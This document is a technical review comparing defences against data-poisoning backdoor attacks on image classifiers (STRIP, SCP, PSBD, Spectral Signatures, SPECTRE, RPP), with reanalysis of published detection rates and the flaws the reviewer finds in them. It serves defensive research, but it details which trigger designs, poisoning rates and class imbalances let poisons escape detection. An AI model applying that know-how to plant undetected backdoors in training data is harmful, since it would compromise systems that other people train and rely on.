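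STRIP's lower result on Tiny ImageNet is harder to explain. The images are twice as wide and high as those in CIFAR-10, but so is the trigger, which covers 0.9% of the image in both datasets. The attack succeeded on 99.8% of triggered test images, so the network had learned the backdoor well. Yuan and colleagues found that STRIP caught every BadNets poison on Tiny ImageNet at a similar FPR, so this dataset and general type of trigger don't always lead to a lower result.

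With TrojanNN, the dataset mattered much more. SCP found 92.1% of the poisons on CIFAR-10 and 97.2% on Tiny ImageNet, but only 11.3% on GTSRB. It also flagged 34.5% of the clean GTSRB images, so flagging the same number of images at random would have caught about three times as many poisons. A looser threshold would not solve the problem, because the poisons were generally less stable under brightening than the clean images.

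Guo and colleagues had warned that SCP can fail on road signs because networks may overfit the clean images. That could explain the high FPR but not the missed poisons, since SCP found almost all the BadNets and Label-Consistent poisons on the same dataset, GTSRB. Those attacks use small patches, whereas Blend and WaNet triggers cover or alter the whole picture. SCP found only 29% of the Blend poisons and 13% of the WaNet poisons.

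One possible explanation is that brightening removes the TrojanNN trigger but leaves the road sign recognisable. The network would then assign a brightened poison to its original class, and the changed prediction would make the image look clean. On CIFAR-10, brightening destroys more of the picture, and backdoored networks often assign unrecognisable pictures to the target class, so a poison could keep the target label even after losing its trigger. Li and colleagues do not report the classes that the network predicts for brightened poisons, which would be needed to test this explanation.

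STRIP also did worse on GTSRB, finding 63.9% of the TrojanNN poisons. Blending with another sign may obscure the generated trigger more than it obscures a simple patch, but there is no test of this either. A weak backdoor can't be the reason, because the attack succeeded on every triggered test image.

PSBD leaves the image unchanged, so it avoids both of these problems. On each of the three datasets, it found at least 95% of the TrojanNN poisons, but its FPR was higher for TrojanNN than for the other three attacks. The cause is unknown. The higher FPR did not depend on how much the attack reduced accuracy, since the TrojanNN network was as accurate as the clean one on GTSRB but much less accurate on Tiny ImageNet.

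### ISSBA

ISSBA's designers expected it to evade STRIP, and the results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB partly support this. On those datasets, STRIP detected about three quarters of the ISSBA poisoned samples, compared with almost all the BadNets ones.

On Tiny ImageNet, STRIP found 95.4% of the ISSBA poisons, compared with 88.6% for PSBD, and had less than half the FPR. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it found 99.4%. STRIP also did better on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 in a separate test by Yuan and colleagues at a 10% rate, finding almost 100% of the ISSBA poisons on the former and 77.4% on the latter. The difference between the datasets is therefore unlikely to be due to one implementation, though nobody seems to have explained it. The hidden text may survive blending better in a larger image. Poisons also make up about 96% of the target class on Tiny ImageNet and 53% on CIFAR-10, which could affect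 how strongly the network learns the trigger.

Li and colleagues attribute PSBD's lower TPR on Tiny ImageNet to the network extracting image features poorly. Its accuracy on clean images was only 45.5%, compared with 61.5% for a network trained on clean data. But the network attacked with TrojanNN had an accuracy of 47.0%, and PSBD still found 96.1% of those poisons, so low accuracy alone does not explain the result. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, dropout shifted clean images towards the target class less strongly under ISSBA than under the other attacks, which is a more specific clue.

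SCP found 93.9% of the ISSBA poisons on CIFAR-10 but only 58.4% on GTSRB and 69.1% on Tiny ImageNet. In its original tests on new images, SCP had an AUROC of about 0.95 on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. With its TPR and FPR on Tiny ImageNet in this comparison, SCP's AUROC could be at most about 0.91, so it separated poisoned from clean images less well than in the original tests.

### Label-Consistent and the origin of its poisons

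A strict clean-label attack can poison only images from the target class, which is too small in Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB for a global poisoning rate of 10%. Each Tiny ImageNet class has 500 training images, or 0.5% of the total, and the average GTSRB class has 2.3%.

Other researchers avoided this combination. Their clean-label attack was usually SIG, which overlays the same wave pattern on every poisoned image. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (2023) leaves SIG out of its Tiny ImageNet tests because the attack is impossible there at poisoning rates of 1% or 10%. *WPDA* uses SIG on that dataset only at rates below 1%. Yuan and colleagues reduced the rate to 5% for clean-label attacks and left them out of their main Tiny ImageNet results.

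Li and colleagues include Label-Consistent on all three datasets and report a 10% poisoning rate for it. For CIFAR-10, they used distorted images that Turner and colleagues published with the original attack. For GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, they used distorted images from BackdoorBench, whose project page offers them for download but has no instructions for building a 10% training set from them. Neither source shows which images received the trigger or what their original labels were.

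The "10%" probably refers to the whole training set, which would mean 5,000 poisons on CIFAR-10, rather than to the target class alone, which would mean 500. The results for Spectral Signatures support this reading. In almost every CIFAR-10 test at 5% or 10%, the method discarded very nearly half of the 50,000 images. For Label-Consistent at 5%, its TPR was 89.5% and its FPR 47.9%. With 2,500 poisons in the set, these rates give 24,990 discarded images, which is very nearly half. With 250 poisons, they give only 24,054.

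In the 2025 comparison, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under Label-Consistent was 85.0%, only 0.3 percentage points lower than without an attack. If all 5,000 poisons had come from the target class, the network would probably have misclassified that class's clean images, as happened in Turner and colleagues' test at this rate, and lost nearly ten points of overall accuracy.

The GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet results also suggest that the Label-Consistent attack used far more poisons than the target class could supply. The TPR of Spectral Signatures in these tests depended mainly on how many poisoned and clean images had the target label. On each dataset, the TPR was the same for Label-Consistent as for TrojanNN and ISSBA, which change the labels of their poisons, so Label-Consistent probably used just as many.

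The most likely explanation is that many of the Label-Consistent poisons were distorted images from other classes, relabelled as the target class. The training set may instead have contained extra copies of target-class images. The published descriptions don't show which is correct, so the Label-Consistent rows are weak evidence about clean-label attacks. This matters particularly for PSBD, which missed almost all the poisons in some of Yang and colleagues' clean-label tests.

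The rows still show how the detectors respond to these particular images. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, STRIP found nearly all the poisons, as expected for a method that ignores the given labels. On Tiny ImageNet it found only 46.0%, although the attack succeeded on 99.7% of triggered test images. The trigger evidently controlled the prediction for ordinary images but often failed to control it once they were blended with others. Without knowing how the poisons were made, it is hard to tell whether the trigger, the distortion or the source images caused this.

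PSBD's TPR on Tiny ImageNet rose from 83.9% to 98.3% when the poisoning rate was halved to 5%, although Li and colleagues expected fewer poisons to make detection harder. A looser threshold may explain the rise, since PSBD's FPR also increased, from 3.9% to 10.0%. It can't explain SCP's improvement, because SCP's TPR rose by 24 points while its FPR fell from 18.7% to 9.2%.

### Comparing detectors with different false positive rates

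The detectors in the table discard very different proportions of clean images. STRIP's FPR was between 9% and 12%, PSBD's was between 4% and 22%, and SCP's was between 19% and 36%. A higher TPR alone therefore doesn't show that one method separates poisons from clean images better than another.

A comparison is still clear when one method found at least as many poisoned images as the other while flagging fewer clean ones. By this standard, STRIP was better than PSBD in six of the 12 tests and worse in four. In the other two, TrojanNN and ISSBA on GTSRB, PSBD had a much higher TPR but about twice the FPR.

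| Dataset | STRIP better | PSBD better | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TrojanNN, Label-Consistent | BadNets, ISSBA | none |
| GTSRB | BadNets, Label-Consistent | none | TrojanNN, ISSBA |
| Tiny ImageNet | TrojanNN, ISSBA | BadNets, Label-Consistent | none |

For Label-Consistent on CIFAR-10, STRIP beat PSBD by 0.2 percentage points in TPR and 1.3 in FPR, which is too little to matter. The difference was larger for BadNets on GTSRB, where PSBD discarded about 7,100 clean images and missed around 50 poisoned ones, while STRIP discarded 3,400 and missed about four. PSBD's TPR was more consistent across the 12 tests, but STRIP was often the better choice for a known attack of this kind.

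PSBD had a clearer advantage over SCP. Its FPR was lower in all 12 tests, and it found at least as many poisoned samples in eight of them. In the other four, SCP's TPR was higher by at most 5.4 percentage points.

The AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so it would allow a fairer comparison. Li and colleagues report it only on Tiny ImageNet and only for PSBD and one rival, CD-L, which leaves out STRIP and SCP. CD-L searches each image for the smallest part that preserves the network's output and flags images where this part is unusually small. The average AUROC over seven attacks was 0.967 for PSBD and 0.737 for CD-L.

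Some of the AUROC figures also conflict with the main results. If a detector has a TPR of $t$ and an FPR of $f$ at some threshold, its ROC curve passes through that point and never falls after it. Therefore,

$$\text{AUROC} \geq t(1-f) \geq t-f$$

The lower limit $t-f$ on AUROC also holds for averages over several runs. Under Label-Consistent, CD-L had a TPR of 93.1% and an FPR of 20.3%, so its AUROC should be at least 0.728, but the published value is 0.548. For ISSBA, the minimum is 0.841 and the published value is 0.801. Either the two sets of figures come from different data or different scores, or at least one contains an error. CD-L may therefore be more competitive than its average AUROC suggests.

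The variation between runs is also hard to judge, because Li and colleagues omit the variances, which they call relatively small. Their tables for 10% and 5% are supposed to contain the same Adaptive-Blend results, but SCP's TPR on Tiny ImageNet is 65.1% in one and 50.5% in the other. Either one value is wrong or two sets of runs produced quite different averages, so small differences between methods in the main table deserve little weight.

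### The accuracy of the networks

The CIFAR-10 networks were less accurate than usual. Without an attack, Li and colleagues' network classified 85.3% of clean test images correctly. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a later paper on the benchmark of that name, gives 93.65% for a closely related network. Poisoning doesn't explain the difference, because the network in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) was still 93.42% accurate under a TrojanNN attack at 10%, compared with 84.1% for Li and colleagues' network.

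The main cause of the low accuracy is probably the lack of data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used augmentation only for the Adaptive-Blend network, which had an accuracy of 93.8%. A network trained without augmentation may fit its training images more closely and respond differently to blending, brightening or dropout. PSBD doesn't seem to need a network trained this way, since it also worked against most of the attacks on Yang and colleagues' more accurate networks. But Li and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with more accurate CIFAR-10 networks, so the effect on STRIP and SCP is unknown.

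On Tiny ImageNet, the clean network's accuracy was 61.5%, slightly higher than the 57.8% in *BackdoorBench*. The problem here is that accuracy varied between attacks, from 60.8% under BadNets and 59.5% under Label-Consistent to 47.0% under TrojanNN and 45.5% under ISSBA.

ISSBA doesn't necessarily cause such a loss. In Yuan and colleagues' test on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was 56.0% under ISSBA and 56.1% under BadNets. Li and colleagues took the TrojanNN and ISSBA poisons ready-made from BackdoorBench, so there may be a mismatch in how they prepared or augmented the images. However, the same two attacks lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and not at all on GTSRB.

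A loss of about 15 percentage points could alert the owner, so a successful attacker would be unlikely to produce the networks used for the TrojanNN and ISSBA results on Tiny ImageNet. These results may also understate how well PSBD works under normal conditions, since its FPRs on that dataset were highest for these two attacks. STRIP's lead over PSBD in both tests could shrink or disappear with better-trained networks.

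## How the removal rule fixed the scores of Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE

In Li and colleagues' 2025 comparison, Spectral Signatures discarded slightly more than half of the clean images in every test at a 10% poisoning rate. At the same rate, its successor SPECTRE found about 95% of the poisons on CIFAR-10 but only 52% on GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, and it discarded between 45% and 50% of the clean images. Li and colleagues suggest that large or complex triggers may leave a spectral signature that is hard to capture, and that the more complex images in Tiny ImageNet weakened the earlier detectors. The removal rule is a simpler explanation and fits the numbers better, because it made both methods remove about half of the training set whatever scores they gave the images.

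Tran and colleagues' published algorithm removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisons from every class. At a poisoning rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, that is 7,500 images per class, but each class without poisons has only about 4,500 images left. Applied literally, the rule would delete nine of the ten classes. The published results fit a version that removes at most half of each class, perhaps on the assumption that at least half of any class is clean.

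Li and colleagues used the backdoor-toolbox code for both methods but don't describe the removal rule. The capped rule is therefore inferred from their results, and the calculations in this section are a reconstruction, not part of their paper.

### Checking the rule against the published results

Suppose a detector flags half of a training set in which a share $r$ of the images are poisons. The flagged poisons and the flagged clean images must add up to one half:

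$$r\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-r)\cdot\text{FPR} = 0.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{0.5 - r\cdot\text{TPR}}{1-r}$$

The TPR then determines the FPR. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, a TPR of 0.389 gives $(0.5-0.0389)/0.9 = 0.512$, which is the published value. The table shows the same check for all the Spectral Signatures results on CIFAR-10 in the main comparison.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Published TPR | Calculated FPR | Published FPR |
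|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 10% | 38.9% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Blend | 10% | 43.8% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| TrojanNN | 10% | 30.2% | 52.2% | 50.9% |
| Label-Consistent | 10% | 44.7% | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| WaNet | 10% | 45.6% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| ISSBA | 10% | 43.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 1% | 60.8% | 14.5% | 14.5% |

TrojanNN is the exception, because under the formula an FPR of 50.9% would go with a TPR of about 42%, so one of the two published numbers may be a misprint. The other 71 results for the two methods at rates of 5% and 10%, across all three datasets, agree with the formula to within 0.2 percentage points.

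The last row uses a different budget and confirms the first half of the rule. At a poisoning rate of 1%, CIFAR-10 contains 500 poisons, so the rule removes 1.5 times that number, or 750 images, from each class. This is well below half a class, so the cap has no effect. The ten classes lose 7,500 images in total, or 15% of the data, and replacing 0.5 with 0.15 in the formula gives the published FPR. SPECTRE's FPR of 14.4% also fits.

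GTSRB's classes vary widely in size, so the Adaptive-Blend test on that dataset should show both parts of the rule. The budget is 588 images per class, and the cap applies only to classes with fewer than 1,176 images. The rule should therefore flag less than half of the data in total, and both methods flagged about 39%.

With $C$ classes of equal size, the cap starts to affect the classes without poisons at a global poisoning rate of $1/(3C+1)$, which is about 3% for ten classes and 0.17% for 200. Li and colleagues usually used rates of 5% and 10%, which are above both thresholds, so the two detectors removed half of every clean class regardless of the scores.

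### The scores that were possible

The rule also limits the TPR. If poisons make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the target class and the detector flags half of that class, then

$$\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\right) \;\le\; \text{TPR} \;\le\; \min\!\left(1,\;\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\right)$$

The detector reaches the upper limit when it flags poisons first, and the lower limit when it flags clean images first.

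On Tiny ImageNet at a poisoning rate of 10%, about 10,000 poisoned and 450 clean images share the target label, and the rule flags 5,225 of them. If all 5,225 are poisoned, the TPR is 52.25%. If they include all 450 clean images, the other 4,775 are poisoned and the TPR is 47.75%. The TPR must fall within this range however the images are ranked.

| Dataset and poisoning rate | Poisons in target class | Possible TPR | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE |
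|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 34% | 0% to 100% | 82.0% to 97.7% | 96.9% to 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 53% | 5% to 95% | 30.2% to 45.6% | 95.0% to 95.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 5% | 91% | 45.2% to 54.7% | 45.2% to 45.3% | 54.7% to 54.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10% | 96% | 47.75% to 52.25% | 47.8% to 48.0% | 52.2% |

SPECTRE slightly exceeds the limit in a few cases, probably because the exact number of clean images in the target class depends on which images the attack picked at random.

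On Tiny ImageNet, Spectral Signatures scored at the lower limit and SPECTRE at the upper limit for nearly every attack. The largest exception is BadNets at 10%, where Spectral Signatures found about 25 more poisoned images than the minimum. Even a detector given the exact list of poisoned images would have failed all of these tests by Li and colleagues' 80% standard.

The GTSRB results show the same pattern. The two TPRs were 47.6% and 52.4% at a poisoning rate of 10%, and about 45% and 55% at 5%. Each pair adds up to 100%, as the two limits do whenever poisons are the majority. At both rates, the limits imply that the target class had about 210 images before the attack. The average GTSRB class has about 900, so the target class was unusually small, and the poisons outnumbered its clean images.

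The cap would also have left many poisons in the data. On CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, at least 250 of the 5,000 poisons would remain even with a perfect ranking, over three times as many as Turner and colleagues needed to plant a BadNets backdoor. On Tiny ImageNet, at least 4,775 would remain, and when Spectral Signatures reached its lower limit, it left 5,225 poisons and no clean images in the target class.

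### Why Spectral Signatures did so much better at 5%

On CIFAR-10, the removal rule allows a wide range of scores, so the results depend on how well each method ranks the images. For BadNets, the TPR of Spectral Signatures fell from 97.7% at a 5% poisoning rate to 38.9% at 10%, where poisons became the majority of the target class and the ranking reversed.

| | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons in the target class | 2,500 | 5,000 |
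| Clean images in the target class | 4,750 | 4,500 |
| Images flagged in this class | 3,625 | 4,750 |
| Poisons among them | 2,443 | 1,945 |
| Share of the class's clean images flagged | 25% | 62% |

At a 10% poisoning rate, choosing half the class at random would have found half of the poisoned samples. Spectral Signatures found fewer than that for all six attacks, as expected from the geometry of a class that is 53% poison.

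Zhu and colleagues happened to test the other side of this boundary. They took 500 poisons from each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes, so the target class had 4,500 poisons and 5,000 clean images, making it 47% poisoned. Spectral Signatures found between 57% and 62% of the poisons, slightly more than half instead of slightly less. Its FPR for BadNets was 48.85%, exactly what the formula gives if the method flagged half of every class.

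The tests on 100 classes of ImageNet repeat the Tiny ImageNet result. The target class had 4,950 poisons and 500 clean images, so the TPR could only fall between 44.95% and 55.05%. Spectral Signatures scored 44.95% for four of the six attacks, 45.13% for WaNet and 48.12% for BadNets.

### What SPECTRE's results mean

SPECTRE's FPR of 45% on CIFAR-10 is the lowest that the rule allows. Half of the nine clean classes is 20,250 images, or 45% of the clean images in the training set. SPECTRE therefore flagged almost no clean images of the target class. If it had removed images only from that class, the same ranking would have given a TPR of 95% and an FPR close to zero.

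Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE to remove images only from the highest-scoring class. Qi and colleagues followed this design when they tested their adaptive attacks, but for Spectral Signatures they removed images from every class. Li and colleagues' comparison seems to have used a version of SPECTRE that removed images from every class. It is unknown whether SPECTRE would have picked the right class in these tests, since its original experiments used far fewer poisoned images.

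In Li and colleagues' tests, SPECTRE was at the upper limit even when the poisons were the majority. This is surprising, because its robust estimator should then have treated the clean images as the outliers. It did so in Zhu and colleagues' tests on 100 ImageNet classes, where SPECTRE was at or near the lower limit for five of the six attacks. One possible explanation is that the toolbox version estimates the mean and covariance from trusted clean images, which would prevent the poisons from distorting them. Zhu and colleagues list SPECTRE as using no clean data. If this explanation is right, the two papers tested rather different methods under the same name.

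### Weaknesses that a better budget would not remove

Even with a sensible cap, Spectral Signatures would still fail against a poisoned majority and need an estimate of the number of poisons. The 1.5 rule in the 2025 comparison gave it the true number of poisons, which a real defender wouldn't have, but also applied it to nine or more classes where that number was wrong.

The original method also has trouble when there are too few poisons. In Hayase and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it worked once there were at least 512. Together with the results above, this suggests it works best when poisons make up roughly 10% to 40% of their class. The upper end is uncertain because nobody seems to have tested the method systematically between 34% and 47%.

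Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) obtained poor results even inside this range in *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*. They altered a single pixel of CIFAR-10 images by varying amounts. Some tests used 1,000 poisons from one class (17% of the target class), and others used 3,000 poisons from three classes (38%). They argue that a defender is unlikely to know the number of poisons, so they fixed the FPR at 50% instead of using Tran and colleagues' rule. At a lower FPR, the defence would have found hardly any poisons.

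The TPR was between 39% and 67%, and in eight of the 12 tests it was below the 50% that random flagging would achieve. Neither a poisoned majority nor a cap can explain this. However, Xiang and colleagues applied one threshold to all classes, which may have put the target class at a disadvantage, because a class whose clean images vary a lot would exceed that threshold more often than others. They also gave Activation Clustering, but not Spectral Signatures, the identity of the target class.

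### How other papers set the budget

The methods have no standard removal budget, so a TPR for Spectral Signatures means little unless the paper also gives the number of images removed. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* removes "1.5 * p of samples in each class" for both Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE. This resembles Tran and colleagues' rule, but the effect depends on what $p$ measures. In CIFAR-10 with a global poisoning rate of 1%, the target class has 500 poisons among about 5,450 images. If $p$ is the number of poisons, the defender removes 750 images from that class and could find every poison. If $p$ is the global rate, the defender removes 1.5% of the class, or 82 images, and the TPR is at most about 16%.

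*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) computes singular vectors separately for each class and removes the highest-scoring 15% of the data. The defender doesn't need to know the number of poisons, but loses at least a tenth of the clean images whenever poisons make up less than 5% of the data. If the defender removed 15% of each class in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 set with a 10% poisoning rate, the method would flag 1,425 images in the target class, so its TPR could be at most 28.5%.

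In BackdoorBench's *detection pretrain.spectral*, the user chooses a percentile of the scores as the cut-off. A second BackdoorBench version, which also retrains the network, applies the cut-off to all classes unless the user names the target class. Naming it would avoid removing clean images from the other classes, but few defenders could name it.

When the removal budget is fixed and poisons are rare, nearly all of the removed images are clean, so the FPR mostly reflects the size of the budget. In one set of Qi and colleagues' tests, Spectral Signatures discarded 17.8% or 17.9% of the clean images whatever the attack.

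Reporting results over many budgets avoids much of this problem. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* plots precision against the share of poisons found as the defender removes more samples. Removing 2% of the data found over half of the poisons in every attack but one. For that attack, the defender had to remove the highest-scoring 60% of the data to find 80% of the poisons. A single fixed budget would have hidden most of this difference, and a budget of half the data would have made the method look wasteful against every attack.

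## 2026: Tests with fewer poisons, unbalanced classes and other clean-label attacks

Li and colleagues' 2025 comparison mostly used 2,500 or 5,000 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, far more than many attacks need, and its only clean-label attack may not have been strictly clean-label. Two papers from 2026 tested detectors under other conditions. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues made one class much larger than the rest. Yang and colleagues mostly used poisoning rates of 1% to 5% and included four clean-label attacks. Each group also introduced its own detector, so neither was neutral.

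### Unbalanced classes

Lin and colleagues measure imbalance by dividing the size of the largest class by that of the smallest. In their main tests on CIFAR-10, they cut nine of the ten classes to the same smaller size. At a ratio of 100, the large class would have 5,000 images and the others 50 each. The attacker relabels images from the small classes as belonging to the large one.

On handwritten digits, the same number of BadNets poisons gave a higher attack success rate as the classes became more imbalanced. Under extreme imbalance, a poisoning rate of 0.3% was enough to push attack success above 95%.

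The table gives the TPR and then the FPR, in per cent, for two older detectors on CIFAR-10. SIG is the clean-label attack that overlays a wave pattern. Every attack succeeded on more than 90% of triggered images.

| Detector | Attack | Balanced | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | BadNets | 93.1 / 5.6 | 55.6 / 1.2 | 29.7 / 5.3 |
| Spectral Signatures | TrojanNN | 60.2 / 10.7 | 54.7 / 2.0 | 58.3 / 4.2 |
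| Spectral Signatures | ISSBA | 45.5 / 4.2 | 39.5 / 1.9 | 20.8 / 18.7 |
| Spectral Signatures | SIG | 61.0 / 20.1 | 62.1 / 25.2 | 10.0 / 5.0 |
| STRIP | BadNets | 98.5 / 10.3 | 90.2 / 18.9 | 49.5 / 22.4 |
| STRIP | TrojanNN | 33.1 / 11.0 | 20.7 / 10.5 | 12.0 / 17.4 |
| STRIP | ISSBA | 48.6 / 19.7 | 40.2 / 22.8 | 18.2 / 20.6 |
| STRIP | SIG | 94.3 / 22.1 | 88.6 / 30.7 | 42.2 / 31.1 |

At a ratio of 100, STRIP flagged a smaller share of the TrojanNN and ISSBA poisons than of the clean images. Lin and colleagues suggest that clean images from small classes naturally have low entropy in these networks, which makes STRIP's threshold unreliable. They also argue that the large class dominates any statistic computed over the whole dataset.

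For Spectral Signatures, the in-class poisoning rate may matter as much as the imbalance. At a global rate of 0.3%, the balanced dataset has 150 poisons, which make up 2.9% of the target class. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the dataset shrinks to about 5,450 images, so the same global rate gives 16 poisons, or 0.3% of the target class. By Tran and colleagues' lemma, the smaller group would have to lie about three times as far from the clean images to be separable.

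Lin and colleagues don't state the poisoning rate for these tests, though they used 0.3% in several others. The rate probably differed between attacks, because the number of samples that Spectral Signatures removes normally depends on the number of poisons, and its FPR on the balanced dataset varied from 4% to 20%. If the number of samples they removed from each of the ten classes was 1.5 times the total number of poisons, the poisoning rates ranged from about 0.3% for ISSBA to 1.4% for SIG.

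They also describe the attacker as relabelling every poison, without saying whether SIG was an exception. Their SIG results are therefore uncertain evidence about clean-label attacks.

SCP's main problem was false positives. Against BadNets, it flagged 19% of the clean images in the balanced dataset and 84% at a ratio of 10. Hou and colleagues had found that SCP flags most clean images of the target class, and at a ratio of 10 that class holds over half of the dataset. The size of the target class can't fully explain the false positives, though, because SCP flagged only 45% of clean images at a ratio of 100, where that class holds over 90% of the dataset. Lin and colleagues did not test PSBD.

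### Two very different results for STRIP on TrojanNN

STRIP found 33.1% of the TrojanNN poisons in Lin and colleagues' balanced dataset but 99.6% in Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10. Both papers name the 2018 attack by Liu and colleagues, but that attack computes its trigger from a chosen network, so two groups using it can get different triggers. Li and colleagues used ready-made poisons from BackdoorBench, while Lin and colleagues don't say how they generated theirs.

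Several possible causes can be ruled out. The classes were of equal size in both tests. STRIP's FPR was almost the same, at 11.0% and 11.2%, so neither test used a stricter threshold. The two groups also got similar results for STRIP on BadNets, so a fault in either implementation is unlikely. A weak backdoor can't explain the miss rate of two thirds, because the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

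SCP's results suggest that the TrojanNN poisons differed between the two papers. SCP found 67% of them in Lin and colleagues' test and 92% in Li and colleagues', but its TPR for BadNets and for ISSBA was almost the same in both papers. Lin and colleagues' TrojanNN trigger may be fainter or easier to obscure.

The poisoning rate could also contribute. Li and colleagues used 10%, probably far more than Lin and colleagues. When Li and colleagues halved the rate on road signs, STRIP missed a larger share of the TrojanNN poisons. Training also differed, since Lin and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped the images, while Li and colleagues used no augmentation for this attack. Running both versions of STRIP on the same poisoned images would separate these causes, but nobody seems to have done it.

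Like TrojanNN, Adaptive-Blend differs between papers. STRIP found 88% of the Adaptive-Blend poisons in Lin and colleagues' test and 1.4% in Li and colleagues'. Spectral Signatures found 84% in Lin and colleagues' test and 13% in the test by Qi and colleagues, who designed the attack. Lin and colleagues' version was evidently much easier to detect, perhaps because it had more poisons or fewer cover samples.

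### RPP: adding noise to the image

RPP, short for Randomized Probability Perturbation, belongs to the same family as STRIP and SCP. It adds random noise to an image and measures how much the network's probabilities change. The defender needs about 100 clean images and takes these steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Make $J$ noisy copies of each image by adding Gaussian noise $\epsilon_j$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its pixels. Lin and colleagues used $J=3$ and, on CIFAR-10, $\sigma=1$.
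3. For each copy, find the class whose probability $p_k$ changed most, and average these changes:
$$\text{RPP}(x) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_k\big|p_k(x)-p_k(x+\epsilon_j)\big|$$
4. Score the $n$ clean images in the same way and choose a tolerated error rate $\alpha$. The threshold is the clean score in position $\alpha(n+1)$, rounded up, counting from the lowest.
5. Flag every training image whose score is at or below the threshold.

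If noise lowers the probability of "truck" from 0.95 to 0.20 and raises "bird" from 0.02 to 0.60, the largest change is 0.75. An image with a strong trigger should keep its label with high confidence, so its score should be near zero.

On the balanced dataset, RPP found at least 89% of the poisons for each of ten attacks. At an imbalance ratio of 100, it found every BadNets poison, but only 75% of those from TrojanNN, 74% from SIG and 52% from ISSBA. Imbalance therefore also weakens RPP, though less than it weakens STRIP and Spectral Signatures.

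RPP's results on balanced classes are surprisingly good for a method based on noise. When Guo and colleagues replaced brightening with random noise in SCP, it detected WaNet and ISSBA no better than guessing. RPP found about 94% of the poisons from both. RPP uses probabilities and their test used only labels, but it is unclear whether that explains such a large difference.

Lin and colleagues call RPP a certified detector because they prove two guarantees. One limits false positives. A clean image drawn from the same source as the defender's clean images has a probability of at most

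$$\alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

of being flagged. With $\alpha=0.05$ and 100 clean images, the limit is 6.0%. It holds on average over possible sets of clean images, and for any one set of 100, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points.

In the main experiments, the FPR on the balanced dataset was above 6% for seven of the ten attacks and reached 19.6%. This is probably because the network has fitted the training images but not the defender's clean ones, which could also raise STRIP's FPR. Lin and colleagues checked the limit using unseen images on both sides, so their check could not reveal this problem.

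The other guarantee concerns the poisons. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to the target class for a triggered image, $q$ an upper limit on the probability of the target class for noisy copies of the same image without the trigger, and $t$ an upper limit on the poison's score. The theorem states that RPP is certain to detect the poison if the trigger $\delta$ is large enough:

$$\|\delta\| \ge \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p-t)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\big)$$

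$\|\delta\|$ is the length of the trigger, treated as a vector of pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same function as in STRIP's threshold. With $\sigma=1$, $p=0.99$, $t=0.5$ and $q=0.1$, the trigger must be at least 1.26 long.

The published proof does not establish this. It derives a lower limit on the poison's score,

$$\text{RPP}(x+\delta) \ge p-\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

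but RPP flags images with low scores, so a guarantee of detection needs an upper limit. For a trigger of length 2 and the same numbers, the formula shows only that the score is at least 0.23. It could be 0.9, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the poison. A large trigger that noise destroys completely is a counterexample of this kind.

The theorem avoids the problem by assuming an upper limit $t$ on the poison's score. In practice, Lin and colleagues set $t$ equal to the detection threshold, which assumes that RPP detects the poison, so the inequality is better read as a condition that every detected poison must meet. Checking it also requires the trigger, which a defender doesn't have. The evidence that RPP finds poisons is therefore experimental, as it is for PSBD.

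### PSBD with fewer poisons

Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, keeping only attacks that succeeded on more than 80% of triggered images. Two of their clean-label attacks are new to this report. BAAT uses an attribute of the image's content as the trigger. COMBAT alternates between training a network that generates triggers and training a substitute for the victim's classifier.

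The table shows TPR and FPR, as percentages, for some of the CIFAR-10 tests. SCR is Yang and colleagues' own detector. They gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisons, which a real defender would not know.

| Attack (global poisoning rate) | PSBD | Confusion Training | SPECTRE | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (1%) | 100.0 / 11.3 | 95.2 / 4.0 | 94.8 / 0.1 | 98.2 / 1.0 |
| ISSBA (5%) | 100.0 / 13.5 | 98.2 / 1.9 | 80.4 / 1.0 | 100.0 / 1.4 |
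| Label-Consistent (1%) | 95.8 / 21.9 | 100.0 / 1.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 1.5 |
| SIG (1%) | 2.6 / 19.3 | 99.4 / 3.3 | 99.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 1.7 |
| BAAT (1%) | 0.2 / 26.4 | 100.0 / 4.9 | 97.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 2.4 |
| COMBAT (5%) | 14.1 / 25.8 | 90.8 / 1.7 | 37.5 / 32.9 | 100.0 / 0.7 |
| Average of all 12 attacks | 74.1 / 19.9 | 80.3 / 2.8 | 86.0 / 3.1 | 99.7 / 2.0 |

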